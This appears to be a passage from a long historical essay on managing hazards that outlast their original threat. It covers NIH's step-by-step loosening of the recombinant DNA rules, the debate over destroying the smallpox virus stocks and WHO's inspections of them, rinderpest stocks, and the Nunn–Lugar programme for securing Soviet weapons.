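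In June 1977 a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, examined whether K-12 could become dangerous. It drew on specialists in infectious disease, whose expertise had been scarce at Asilomar. Talbot reports a consensus among the experts that the strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and an experiment usually adds no more than one gene to the thousands a bacterium already has.

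Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH tested the third danger in animals. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. If working viral DNA got out of the bacteria and into the animals' cells, the mice should become infected. They reported that the living bacteria did not infect the mice.

A related study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), measured how infectious the bare viral DNA was. In mice, injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the virus. Animals that swallowed the DNA did not become infected, even at about a thousand times the dose that was infectious by injection. This was reassuring about accidents, since people would be more likely to swallow escaped bacteria than to inject themselves with them.

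These results did not show what would happen if a bacterium made a toxin or a hormone inside someone's gut, and they could not be applied automatically to other host organisms or other viruses. They also did not cover deliberate release into the environment or deliberate misuse. The National Academies compare the danger of release to that of the gypsy moth, which was brought to Massachusetts in 1869 for silk production and became a forest pest. In 1982 NIH's committee decided against adding a ban on using the technique for biological weapons because an international convention already prohibited such weapons.

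By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones (copies of recombinant DNA grown in host cells) without any demonstrated harm. If each clone independently had a three-in-a-million chance of causing a noticeable accident, the chance of seeing no accidents in a million clones would be only about 5 per cent, so the true risk per clone was probably lower than three in a million.

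But this calculation applies only to the kinds of experiment that scientists had done, under the precautions they had taken, and not to experiments that the guidelines had banned. It also assumes that people would have noticed any harm, which is doubtful for a cancer that might take decades to appear.

### Relaxing the rules in steps

NIH issued its first major revision of the rules in December 1978, 18 months after the Falmouth workshop. In between, it published two drafts, sent the second to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the later changes.

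| Revision | What NIH relaxed | Newly exempt from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Containment in general, especially for K-12 | Classes of experiment with the lowest suspected hazard |
| January 1980 | Containment for some K-12 work; many researchers now notified only a local committee | No general exemption |
| November 1980 | Containment for more host organisms; notification procedures | No general exemption |
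| July 1981 | All requirements for most K-12 work | Roughly 80 per cent of studies |
| April 1982 | Procedures, with the rules still mandatory for NIH-funded institutions | No general exemption |

Neither Talbot nor Johnson gives the share of experiments exempted in 1978. The 1981 figure comes from Johnson's estimate that about 80 per cent of all studies used K-12. That figure is approximate because the exemption also covered a few other hosts, and later text of the NIH guidelines kept some K-12 experiments under review.

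The first revision, in 1978, came before the mouse results were published in 1979 and before NIH had a formal plan for assessing the risks. The scientists may have shared their results earlier, but the revision was based largely on expert judgement about K-12. The 1981 exemption had more evidence behind it, including the animal tests and several more years without a known accident.

Some of the people who had raised the alarm also changed their minds. In 1974 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss stopped some of his own experiments and circulated a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter limits. The National Library of Medicine records that he later came to see work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* as harmless and asked NIH to ease the rules. Some of the moratorium's supporters said that in 1974 they had imagined work with many strains, including ones that could settle in the human gut, and had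 not expected most researchers to adopt K-12. If so, the danger fell partly because scientists chose a safer way to work, and the early alarm was not simply a mistake.

### The review committee

NIH exempted recombinant DNA experiments one class at a time instead of just declaring the technology safe, which would have given people no way to distinguish between experiments. This limited the damage any single mistake could do. In the earlier comparison of early and late declarations, it makes the possible loss *L* smaller, so weaker evidence is enough for each step. The experiments that still worried people stayed under the rules in the meantime.

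The 1978 revision also set a procedure for further changes, which could be used to tighten the rules as well as relax them. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in an open meeting, and an official then published a decision. NIH enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local biosafety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

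In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and opened the Asilomar conference. A working group disagreed with the proposal, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules mandatory and required advance review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982.

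The standing committee could also address dangers that the original rules had not covered. According to the National Academies, the guidelines expanded beyond laboratory research to cover large-scale production, gene therapy and the release of organisms into the environment. Fredrickson notes that the committee was still meeting in 1990. But in 1996 NIH proposed abolishing it and leaving the approval of gene therapy experiments to the Food and Drug Administration.

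### The case against the scientists' verdict

Critics accept that the rules were loosened in an orderly way but dispute why. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, examines the rise and fall of the American and British controls in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016). She gives much more weight than Talbot does to competition between companies and between countries. Her book *Molecular Politics* describes the 1979 changes as dismantling the NIH controls and moving from prevention to crisis intervention.

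The timing fits her view. Companies were preparing to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bacteria while NIH was easing its rules, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms made in the laboratory. This does not prove that commercial interests decided the outcome, but they gave influential people a reason to prefer reassuring evidence.

Wright's most damaging evidence is about how scientists chose the safety tests. Grist, an environmental magazine, repeats her quotations from a planning meeting's transcript. One participant said that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology". If the organisers chose a test because they expected a good result, that result should reassure people less, even if the experimenters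 ran the test honestly.

Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some test animals, which conflicts with the reassuring account of the experiments. If the living bacteria caused the tumours, that would be evidence against the exemption, but tumours after an injection of purified viral DNA would show little about the danger from escaped bacteria. According to Grist, NIH nevertheless announced at a press conference in 1979 that the research was "perfectly safe". The tests could not support such a broad statement, and NIH's own guidelines still treated some experiments as potentially dangerous.

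Sheldon Krimsky, of Tufts University, observed that scientists seldom think they are open to the influences that affect public officials, according to GMWatch, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering. Most of the experts who judged the hazards wanted the research to continue, and strict containment was expensive and slow. Britain's advisory group, unlike the US committees, gave seats to trade union representatives of laboratory workers, who had more reason to worry about accidents.

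The two readings are partly compatible. The evidence about K-12 justified lighter rules for most K-12 work, and the 1982 vote shows the committee did not simply give researchers whatever they wanted. But Wright and Krimsky have a strong case that the people running the inquiry narrowed it to the hazards they could most easily dismiss. The absence of a disaster since then does not settle the dispute, because a biased inquiry can still reach the right answer. Fredrickson, who admired the Asilomar conference, also thought nobody should judge it by what happened afterwards.

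### The fiftieth-anniversary meeting

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar". According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, they included policymakers, social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants whom the organisers called next-generation leaders. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists pathogen research, biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms among the subjects. About 75 people gathered on the beach for a mock burial of the 1975 conference, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

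Much of the anniversary commentary was about who should decide. One scientist told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not decide alone and that the stakes were now much higher. He also doubted that a meeting like the original could happen again, because the tools had become cheap and widely available. The anniversary essay *Taking responsibility* argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. GMWatch complained that even in 2025 journalists had to register with the organisers.

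Participants in the broader meeting wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than trying to produce a single set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that each entreaty needed the support of only 10 per cent of those attending. In 1975 a small group of specialists had agreed on a statement that NIH could adopt as interim rules the following day. The 2025 meeting heard from many more kinds of people but gave regulators no comparable agreement to act on.

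## What is left after eradication: the smallpox virus stocks

NIH wrote its recombinant DNA rules partly to keep dangerous organisms from escaping from laboratories. Two years after it issued them, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in England. Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a laboratory that studied variola virus. She fell ill with smallpox in August 1978 and died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life while Parker was in hospital.

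A government inquiry concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory was using, and that air had probably carried it up a service duct. The university's lawyers disputed this in court, and magistrates acquitted the university in 1979. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. Before she fell ill, WHO had turned down the laboratory's application to become an official smallpox centre, and Bedson was due to end his smallpox work in December 1978.

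### Why the declaration left out the virus

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 despite Parker's infection, because the declaration covered only the spread of the virus among people. The virus can stay infectious in a freezer for decades, so years without a case did not show whether laboratories still held it. The certifying commission could only ask them what they had.

WHO wanted fewer and better-guarded collections of the smallpox virus, but it did not want every laboratory to destroy its stocks at once, since scientists still needed samples to compare with related viruses such as monkeypox. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) lists the policies that member states adopted in 1980, which included supervising the remaining stocks and monitoring safety in the laboratories that kept them.

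In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories reported holding the virus. Most destroyed their samples or gave them to another laboratory, and by 1984 only two official collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other at a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR, a virology centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

### What the inventory missed

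The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine. Meanwhile, its armed forces were developing the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that the military had kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox virus ready for use. By his account, VECTOR, now one of the two official repositories, worked on the weapon in the late 1980s. Outsiders cannot check many of his details, and Russia has never published a full account of the programme.

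The Soviet authorities also concealed an outbreak. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan, and three died. Health workers contained the outbreak, but the government did not tell WHO, and scientists abroad learned the details only in 2002. A retired Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, blamed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, though others think the outbreak may have had a natural cause. Like the cases that WHO missed in northern China, the outbreak ended long before 1980, so it does not make the declaration wrong. But the concealment is a reason to doubt what the same government said about its stocks.

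Some of the virus may still be hidden. Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) cites a US intelligence assessment that Russia probably keeps some for military use. The evidence is not public, and no search of villages or clinics could confirm or refute the assessment.

A government can also be wrong about its stocks without lying. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold room at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found old vials labelled as smallpox, some dated 1954. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that six of the 16 suspect vials contained virus that could still infect cells. Laboratory staff sequenced the DNA, found three known strains and one previously unrecorded strain, and destroyed the samples in front of witnesses. The vials had been missing for three decades from the inventory of the United States, which hosts one of the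 two repositories.

Oversights like this are likely when many laboratories have to search their own freezers. If each of 75 laboratories had a 2 per cent chance of overlooking a vial, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98^75, or about 78 per cent. Vials can also be wrongly labelled as smallpox. Some found in Pennsylvania in 2021 were marked "smallpox" but contained only vaccinia, the related virus that manufacturers use to make smallpox vaccine.

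### Three decades of postponement

The original plan was to destroy the two official collections as well. In 1990 WHO set up a committee to oversee first recording the virus's genetic make-up and then destroying the stocks. Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* gives the first target date as 1993. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, has returned to the question many times since.

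WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) records that the World Health Assembly's 1999 resolution allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the member states noted that the research would not be finished by then and extended the permission.

| Year | What the Assembly decided | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The two laboratories should destroy the stocks | June 1999 |
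| 1999 | They may keep the stocks temporarily for research | 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | They may keep the stocks for a further temporary period | None |
| 2007 | WHO should review the research in 2010 and inspect both laboratories every two years | None |
| 2011 | The stocks should still be destroyed, once members agree on a date | None; members returned to the subject in 2014 without agreeing |
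| 2016 | WHO's advisers should review whether research still needs live virus | None; new discussion set for 2019 |
| 2024 | The laboratories should continue to keep the virus for research | None; review in 2029 or sooner |

In 1996 the agreed plan was to destroy the virus, and anyone who wanted to keep it had to justify a delay. Under the 2024 decision, the laboratories keep the virus unless the Assembly finds a reason to destroy it. The Assembly has not said what result would complete the research.

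### The arguments for destruction and retention

The danger of an accident is the most direct reason to destroy the virus. An accident happened in Birmingham with a single laboratory's stock, and if the virus escaped today, most people would have no immunity. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a network of health campaigners, points out that WHO's inspectors keep finding things to improve at both repositories. D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, also wanted the stocks destroyed. If no government could lawfully hold the virus, any government or group caught with it would have no innocent explanation.

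Supporters of retention reply that destroying the known stocks would leave any hidden or forgotten ones in place. Researchers have also rebuilt a related virus from synthetic DNA, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that variola was gone for good. If smallpox might return from another source, doctors will need vaccines, tests and drugs, and the case for keeping the known stocks depends on whether scientists still need live variola to develop them.

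Whether live variola is needed depends on the product. Smallpox vaccine contains vaccinia, so manufacturers can make it without variola. Drugs are harder to test because there are no smallpox patients. Researchers therefore test a drug on animals infected with related viruses and check in the laboratory that it also works against live variola.

In 2018 most of WHO's expert advisers saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. They were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. According to WHO, a majority still wanted live virus for developing drugs, because the only approved treatment, tecovirimat, needed a backup that worked in a different way.

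Such a drug, brincidofovir, won approval in the United States in 2021. Yet in November 2024 the advisers recommended that both laboratories work on additional drugs. They had some reason to, since WHO reports that resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare cases of mpox, the disease caused by monkeypox virus, when patients needed long treatment. But the requirement has grown from one drug to two and then to more, and critics can fairly ask how many drugs would be enough.

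The advisers also justify keeping the stocks by pointing to benefits for mpox. Doctors have used tecovirimat against mpox, but the first results of a trial in the DRC, reported in 2024, showed that it did not make patients' sores heal faster. Researchers can also test mpox drugs on monkeypox virus itself, so mpox is a weak reason to keep variola.

Preparedness for smallpox is a better reason. CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* describes experts' concern that the United States could not provide enough tests, vaccines and treatments to contain an outbreak. More research on live virus would help improve inadequate products, but it would not increase the supply of those that already work.

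A simple comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Let *a* be the chance in a given year that smallpox escapes from the two official laboratories, and *h* the chance that it returns from any other source. Let *b* be the share of an outbreak's damage that further research on the stocks would prevent, and *D* the damage without that research. If the laboratories keep the virus, the expected damage is (*a* + *h*)(1 − *b*)*D*. If they destroy it, the expected damage is *hD*. Keeping the virus is therefore the safer choice only when

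*a*(1 − *b*) < *hb*.

If further research would prevent a tenth of the damage, keeping the stocks is the better choice only if *a* is less than one-ninth of *h*. If further research would prevent none of it, *b* is zero, and any chance of an accident makes destroying the stocks the better choice.

Nobody knows these numbers. People who worry about hidden Russian stocks will assume a high *h*, while people who think the existing vaccines and drugs are good enough will assume *b* is close to zero. The comparison assumes that destroying the official stocks would leave *h* unchanged. Henderson's argument implies that *h* would fall, because governments would find it easier to condemn and pursue anyone who still had the virus.

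### The advisory committee and the inspectors

WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has met since 1999. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all research with the live virus, the inspections of the two laboratories and the distribution of viral DNA to other scientists. Its role is officially advisory, but Talk With Rattan reports that in practice WHO can refuse permission for an experiment. In 2018 the committee assessed ten continuing projects, and WHO approved them all.

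WHO's rules forbid genetic engineering of variola and require all work with the live virus to take place in the two repositories' most secure laboratories. By 2005 the committee had approved experiments to alter the virus genetically, but WHO's Director-General overruled it after campaigners and member states objected.

The committee now advises by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus. Its members know the research well, but because the committee exists to supervise that research, it may be slow to conclude that the work is finished. The Assembly makes the final decision, and it has relied heavily on the committee's advice.

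The Assembly's 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect each repository every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight inspections in Atlanta and seven in Koltsovo since 2009. Independent experts usually visit after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory for its annual maintenance. This lets them enter areas that are hard to access while people are working with the virus, but it means they seldom watch that work.

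The inspectors check 16 aspects of how a laboratory manages biological risk. Earlier inspections in Atlanta led to scores of recommendations, including some on pressure suits, accident investigations and staff training. But WHO cannot compel a laboratory to follow them. In its 2017 report on Atlanta, WHO left responsibility for the virus with the CDC and asked it for an improvement plan within 30 days.

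WHO has not always kept to the two-year schedule. Its list of inspections shows none in Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023. In September 2019, a gas explosion during repair work at VECTOR burned a worker and broke windows. Russian officials said that nobody had been working with dangerous organisms in that part of the building, but international inspectors did not return for another four years.

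Even an inspection done on time covers only the collection that a government has declared. It can reduce the chance of another outbreak like Birmingham's, but it can't find a military stockpile held elsewhere or a forgotten box of samples.

### Rinderpest, the other eradicated disease

Governments have gone further in destroying the virus of rinderpest, or cattle plague, which devastated herds in Europe, Asia and Africa. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011. As with smallpox, the declaration covered the disease but not laboratory stocks of the virus. In a survey, Guillaume Fournié and colleagues found that more than 40 laboratories in 35 countries still held some form of it.

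The two organisations asked countries to report their stocks every year, and to destroy them or move them to a small number of approved high-security facilities. These included laboratories in the United States, Japan, Ethiopia and France. The Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections, adopted a policy of "sequence and destroy". Its scientists recorded the samples' genetic sequences and in 2019 destroyed more than 3,000 samples.

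Smallpox researchers have sequenced virus samples without then destroying them. Under WHO's research programme for 2020 to 2023, the CDC was to sequence 40 variola samples and VECTOR was to sequence 50 of the remaining 88. Neither laboratory had to destroy a sample after sequencing it.

The rinderpest programme has cut the number of laboratories with the virus, but the approved facilities have kept some stocks, including vaccine. Rinderpest vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus, so destroying every sample would leave no vaccine to protect cattle if the disease came back. Smallpox vaccine is made from a different virus, so destroying the smallpox stocks would not destroy the vaccine. Those stocks have been harder to give up because the virus infects people and could plausibly be used as a weapon, and because each of the two governments holding it suspects the other.

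### Atlanta after the US withdrawal from WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and a week later the CDC was told to end all collaboration with it. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warned that the United States had to belong to WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. David Evans, a virologist who had twice inspected the Atlanta repository, thought leaving might not make a leak more likely. But he valued the inspections, partly because they kept the two sides talking and gave each some idea of what the other was doing.

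CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete. The government said it would deal with WHO only as needed to leave, which seemed to rule out further inspections. Two days later, WHO (2026) said it regretted the "notification of withdrawal" and had yet to consider it. The legal position is disputed. WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, and BirGün's *The political fault lines of public health* (2026) explains that the US Congress allowed withdrawal in 1948 only if the country had paid its dues. The US still owed dues for 2024 and 2025.

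The inspection in Atlanta went ahead anyway, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) found that the laboratory still met international standards and had no problems that needed immediate correction, although it asked for a plan to deal with some lesser ones. So far, the withdrawal has not ended outside inspection. But WHO's inspectors have always needed the American government's consent to enter, and that government no longer accepts WHO's authority.

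The next inspection in Atlanta is due in 2028. It is unclear from the CDC's announcement and WHO's summary of the 2026 inspection whether the CDC will admit the inspectors again or keep asking WHO's permission for experiments. The Assembly plans to review the stocks by 2029 and could then vote to destroy them. If the United States is still outside WHO, it would take no part in that decision, even though it holds one of the two collections.

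## Securing a former enemy's arsenal: the Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its rivalry with the United States had ended, but its weapons remained, much as variola virus had remained in laboratory freezers after 1980. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) puts the inherited arsenal at 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with 3,429 strategic warheads, the kind carried by long-range missiles and bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

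During the Cold War, Americans had mainly feared that a Soviet leader would order an attack. Now they feared that nobody would control the weapons. Russia could not always pay its guards and scientists, so a warhead, a few kilograms of uranium or an engineer's knowledge might be for sale. The United States could not prevent theft by threatening to retaliate against a government.

### Passing the law

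In August 1991 hardliners held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, captive for three days. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev in Moscow soon afterwards and left doubting that he had kept control of the nuclear weapons.

Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan in November for lack of votes. The American economy was weak, and Harris Wofford had just won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by promising to put domestic needs first. Many politicians thought the end of the Cold War should free money for Americans, and few wanted to explain to voters why it should go to Moscow.

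Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, and they presented the spending as defence rather than foreign aid. In an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, Lugar recalled a warning that the weapons were poorly guarded and that someone outside the chain of command could fire one at the United States. When he asked the Russians what they wanted, they said money and technicians.

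The two senators attached their *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* to a bill about tanks and other conventional arms in Europe. It passed the Senate by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

The act let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year, about 0.14 per cent of the defence budget. It had to take the money from its other programmes, so officials were in no hurry to spend it. The act covered destroying weapons, transporting and storing them safely, and safeguarding against their spread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The effort became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or the Nunn–Lugar programme.

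### Moving and guarding the warheads

Soviet warheads were scattered among hundreds of bases and depots. The new governments agreed to move them to fewer sites in Russia, mostly by rail. The United States paid for shipments and supplied containers, safer rail cars, emergency vehicles and armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire. One Pentagon budget document gives about 48 trainloads carrying 1,000 to 1,500 warheads in all, or some 20 to 30 a train. At that rate, the programme's 600 or so shipments would amount to between 12,000 and 19,000 warhead journeys. Many warheads travelled more than once, first to storage and later to a dismantling plant.

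Guarding the depots took longer because Russia would not say how many needed better security or let Americans in to design it. The two countries agreed on limited access in 2003, and in 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the work. Teams first put up fences as a quick fix, then installed alarms and computerised inventories. They finished most of the main upgrades by the end of 2008, 17 years after the act.

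### Destroying missiles, silos and submarines

START, the arms reduction treaty the superpowers signed in July 1991, already required Russia to give up many of its missiles. American money and equipment helped it do so. Workers took off the warheads, drained the toxic fuel, blew up the silos and cut the launch tubes out of submarines. Scrapping one submarine could remove many warheads at once. A Typhoon submarine carried 20 missiles with ten warheads each, according to NTI (2012), which Nunn co-founded.

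Solid-fuel missiles were harder to destroy because their propellant is moulded into the motor. Ukraine and the United States disagreed for years about how to remove it from SS-24 missiles. Ukraine eventually built a plant to wash the propellant out with water, but in 2015 the United States was still paying to store 160 of the motors.

DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the totals as of 31 May 2013, shortly before the agreement with Russia expired. The last column compares them with the starting stock.

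| | Held in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% |
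| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 | 100% |

DTRA's percentages are higher because they measure progress towards targets for 2018 rather than towards zero. By that measure, warhead deactivation was 82 per cent complete. A "deactivated" warhead no longer had its missile or other delivery vehicle, but had not necessarily been destroyed. Russia dismantled thousands of warheads in its own plants, but no American inspectors observed the work.

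Funding for the main Pentagon projects and the Energy Department's nuclear security work came to about $14 billion in a little over 20 years, not counting the State Department's share. The Congressional Research Service gives no grand total, but its figures for the main Pentagon projects, including later biological work outside Russia, add up to about $7.6 billion by 2015. The Energy Department received another $6.4 billion for nuclear security between 1993 and 2014, some of it for other countries. In 2013 alone, all the agencies spent a total of about $1.65 billion.

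### Nuclear material and Project Sapphire

A terrorist group would find it very hard to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but much easier to make a crude bomb from stolen uranium. The Soviet Union had relied on closed cities and fear of the police to prevent theft, and it kept poor records of the material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Nobody noticed, because the plant routinely wrote off small losses, and the police caught him only by chance.

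The Energy Department therefore paid for better records of the material as well as better locks. It identified 105 sites with 243 buildings that needed help. Crews first fitted hardened doors and barriers, then cameras, detectors and electronic access controls. Managers moved material into fewer buildings where they could, so that there was less to guard.

The United States removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. The Soviet navy had intended it for submarine fuel, and it lay in a poorly protected warehouse at the Ulba metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb, so the warehouse held enough for more than 20. Kazakh officials told the American embassy about the uranium in 1993, and an American engineer flew in early the next year to take samples.

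In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans arrived to carry out Project Sapphire. They worked 12-hour shifts, six days a week, repacking the uranium into 448 shipping containers. In November, military transport planes flew it to the United States, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and equipment. Removing the uranium meant that its security no longer depended on future governments guarding the warehouse for decades.

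Kazakhstan also showed that a job could seem finished when it was not. Engineers sealed the old Soviet test tunnels at Degelen Mountain, which make up most of the tunnels and holes in DTRA's total. Scavengers looking for scrap metal broke some of them open, and scientists learned that the tunnels contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Kazakh, Russian and American teams went back to pour special concrete around the plutonium and did not finish until 2012.

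### The uranium purchase

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993 covering 500 tonnes over 20 years.

Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel is about 4.4 per cent. Russian plants blended each tonne of weapons uranium with *b* tonnes of uranium at about 1.5 per cent. The uranium-235 before and after blending has to balance, so

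0.90 + 0.015*b* = 0.044(1 + *b*).

This gives *b* of about 29.5, so each tonne made around 30 tonnes of fuel and the whole purchase made about 15,000 tonnes. Nobody can make a bomb from this fuel without enriching it again, which takes a large industrial plant. At 25 kilograms a warhead, the 500 tonnes were equivalent to 20,000 warheads.

The purchase was separate from the Nunn–Lugar programme, and American electricity customers paid for most of it through their bills. The fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity for much of the period, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Disputes over price held up deliveries in the 1990s, and the American buyer, a state company that the government privatised in 1998, sometimes put its profits ahead of the agreement's purpose. But deliveries continued through the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013.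 The common explanation is that both sides had a commercial interest in the deal. Nunn–Lugar projects gave Russia no comparable income, and the Russian government wanted them less as the country grew richer. Russia kept several hundred tonnes of highly enriched uranium that the agreement did not cover.

### Chemical weapons and scientists

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons at seven sites. The United States spent roughly $1 billion on destroying them, most of it on a plant at Shchuch'ye, near the Ural Mountains, where nearly half of Russia's nerve gas shells were stored, some small enough to fit in a briefcase. Congress suspected that Russia had not declared everything and withheld construction money for two years. Construction started in March 2003, and the plant began operating six years later.

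In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. As with the smallpox stocks, inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what a government had declared.

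Weapons knowledge was the hardest thing to secure, since nobody could lock it up or destroy it. In 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia agreed to set up a science centre in Moscow that would pay weapons scientists for civilian research. It awarded $836.5 million in grants and supported more than 70,000 former weapons scientists. That averages only about $12,000 each over a decade and a half, but many Russian scientists in the 1990s earned less than $100 a month, and their institutes did not always pay them.

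It is unclear how many of the scientists would otherwise have sold their knowledge. An Energy Department scheme that looked for commercial partners did worse. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, found that American laboratories had spent nearly half the money and that Russian institutes had received about a third. In 2007 the GAO found that the department had inflated its results by counting people who had never worked on weapons.

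### How three countries gave up the weapons on their soil

By May 1992, Russia had brought back the smaller, short-range nuclear weapons from the other republics. That month, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol, in which they joined START and promised to give up nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan soon ratified it, but Ukraine, which had about 1,900 strategic warheads, hesitated.

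Ukrainian leaders wanted compensation for the uranium and protection against Russia. In January 1994 they made a bargain with the American and Russian presidents. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States helped to pay for this by giving Russia an advance on the uranium purchase. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn–Lugar aid. Over the next two decades, Congress provided $594 million for destroying missiles, bombers and silos in Ukraine, compared with $64.6 million for Kazakhstan and $3.3 million for Belarus.

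The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. NTI notes that the three countries gave up more weapons than Britain, France and China had combined.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council for help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want to promise to fight.

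Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Its officials have claimed that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which is false according to the memorandum's text. They have also claimed that Russia made the agreement with a different Ukrainian government from the one in power in 2014. The United States and Britain say they kept their promises by consulting, imposing sanctions and sending arms. Many Ukrainians think their country gave up real weapons for a piece of paper, and in 2023 Bill Clinton said he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to give them up.

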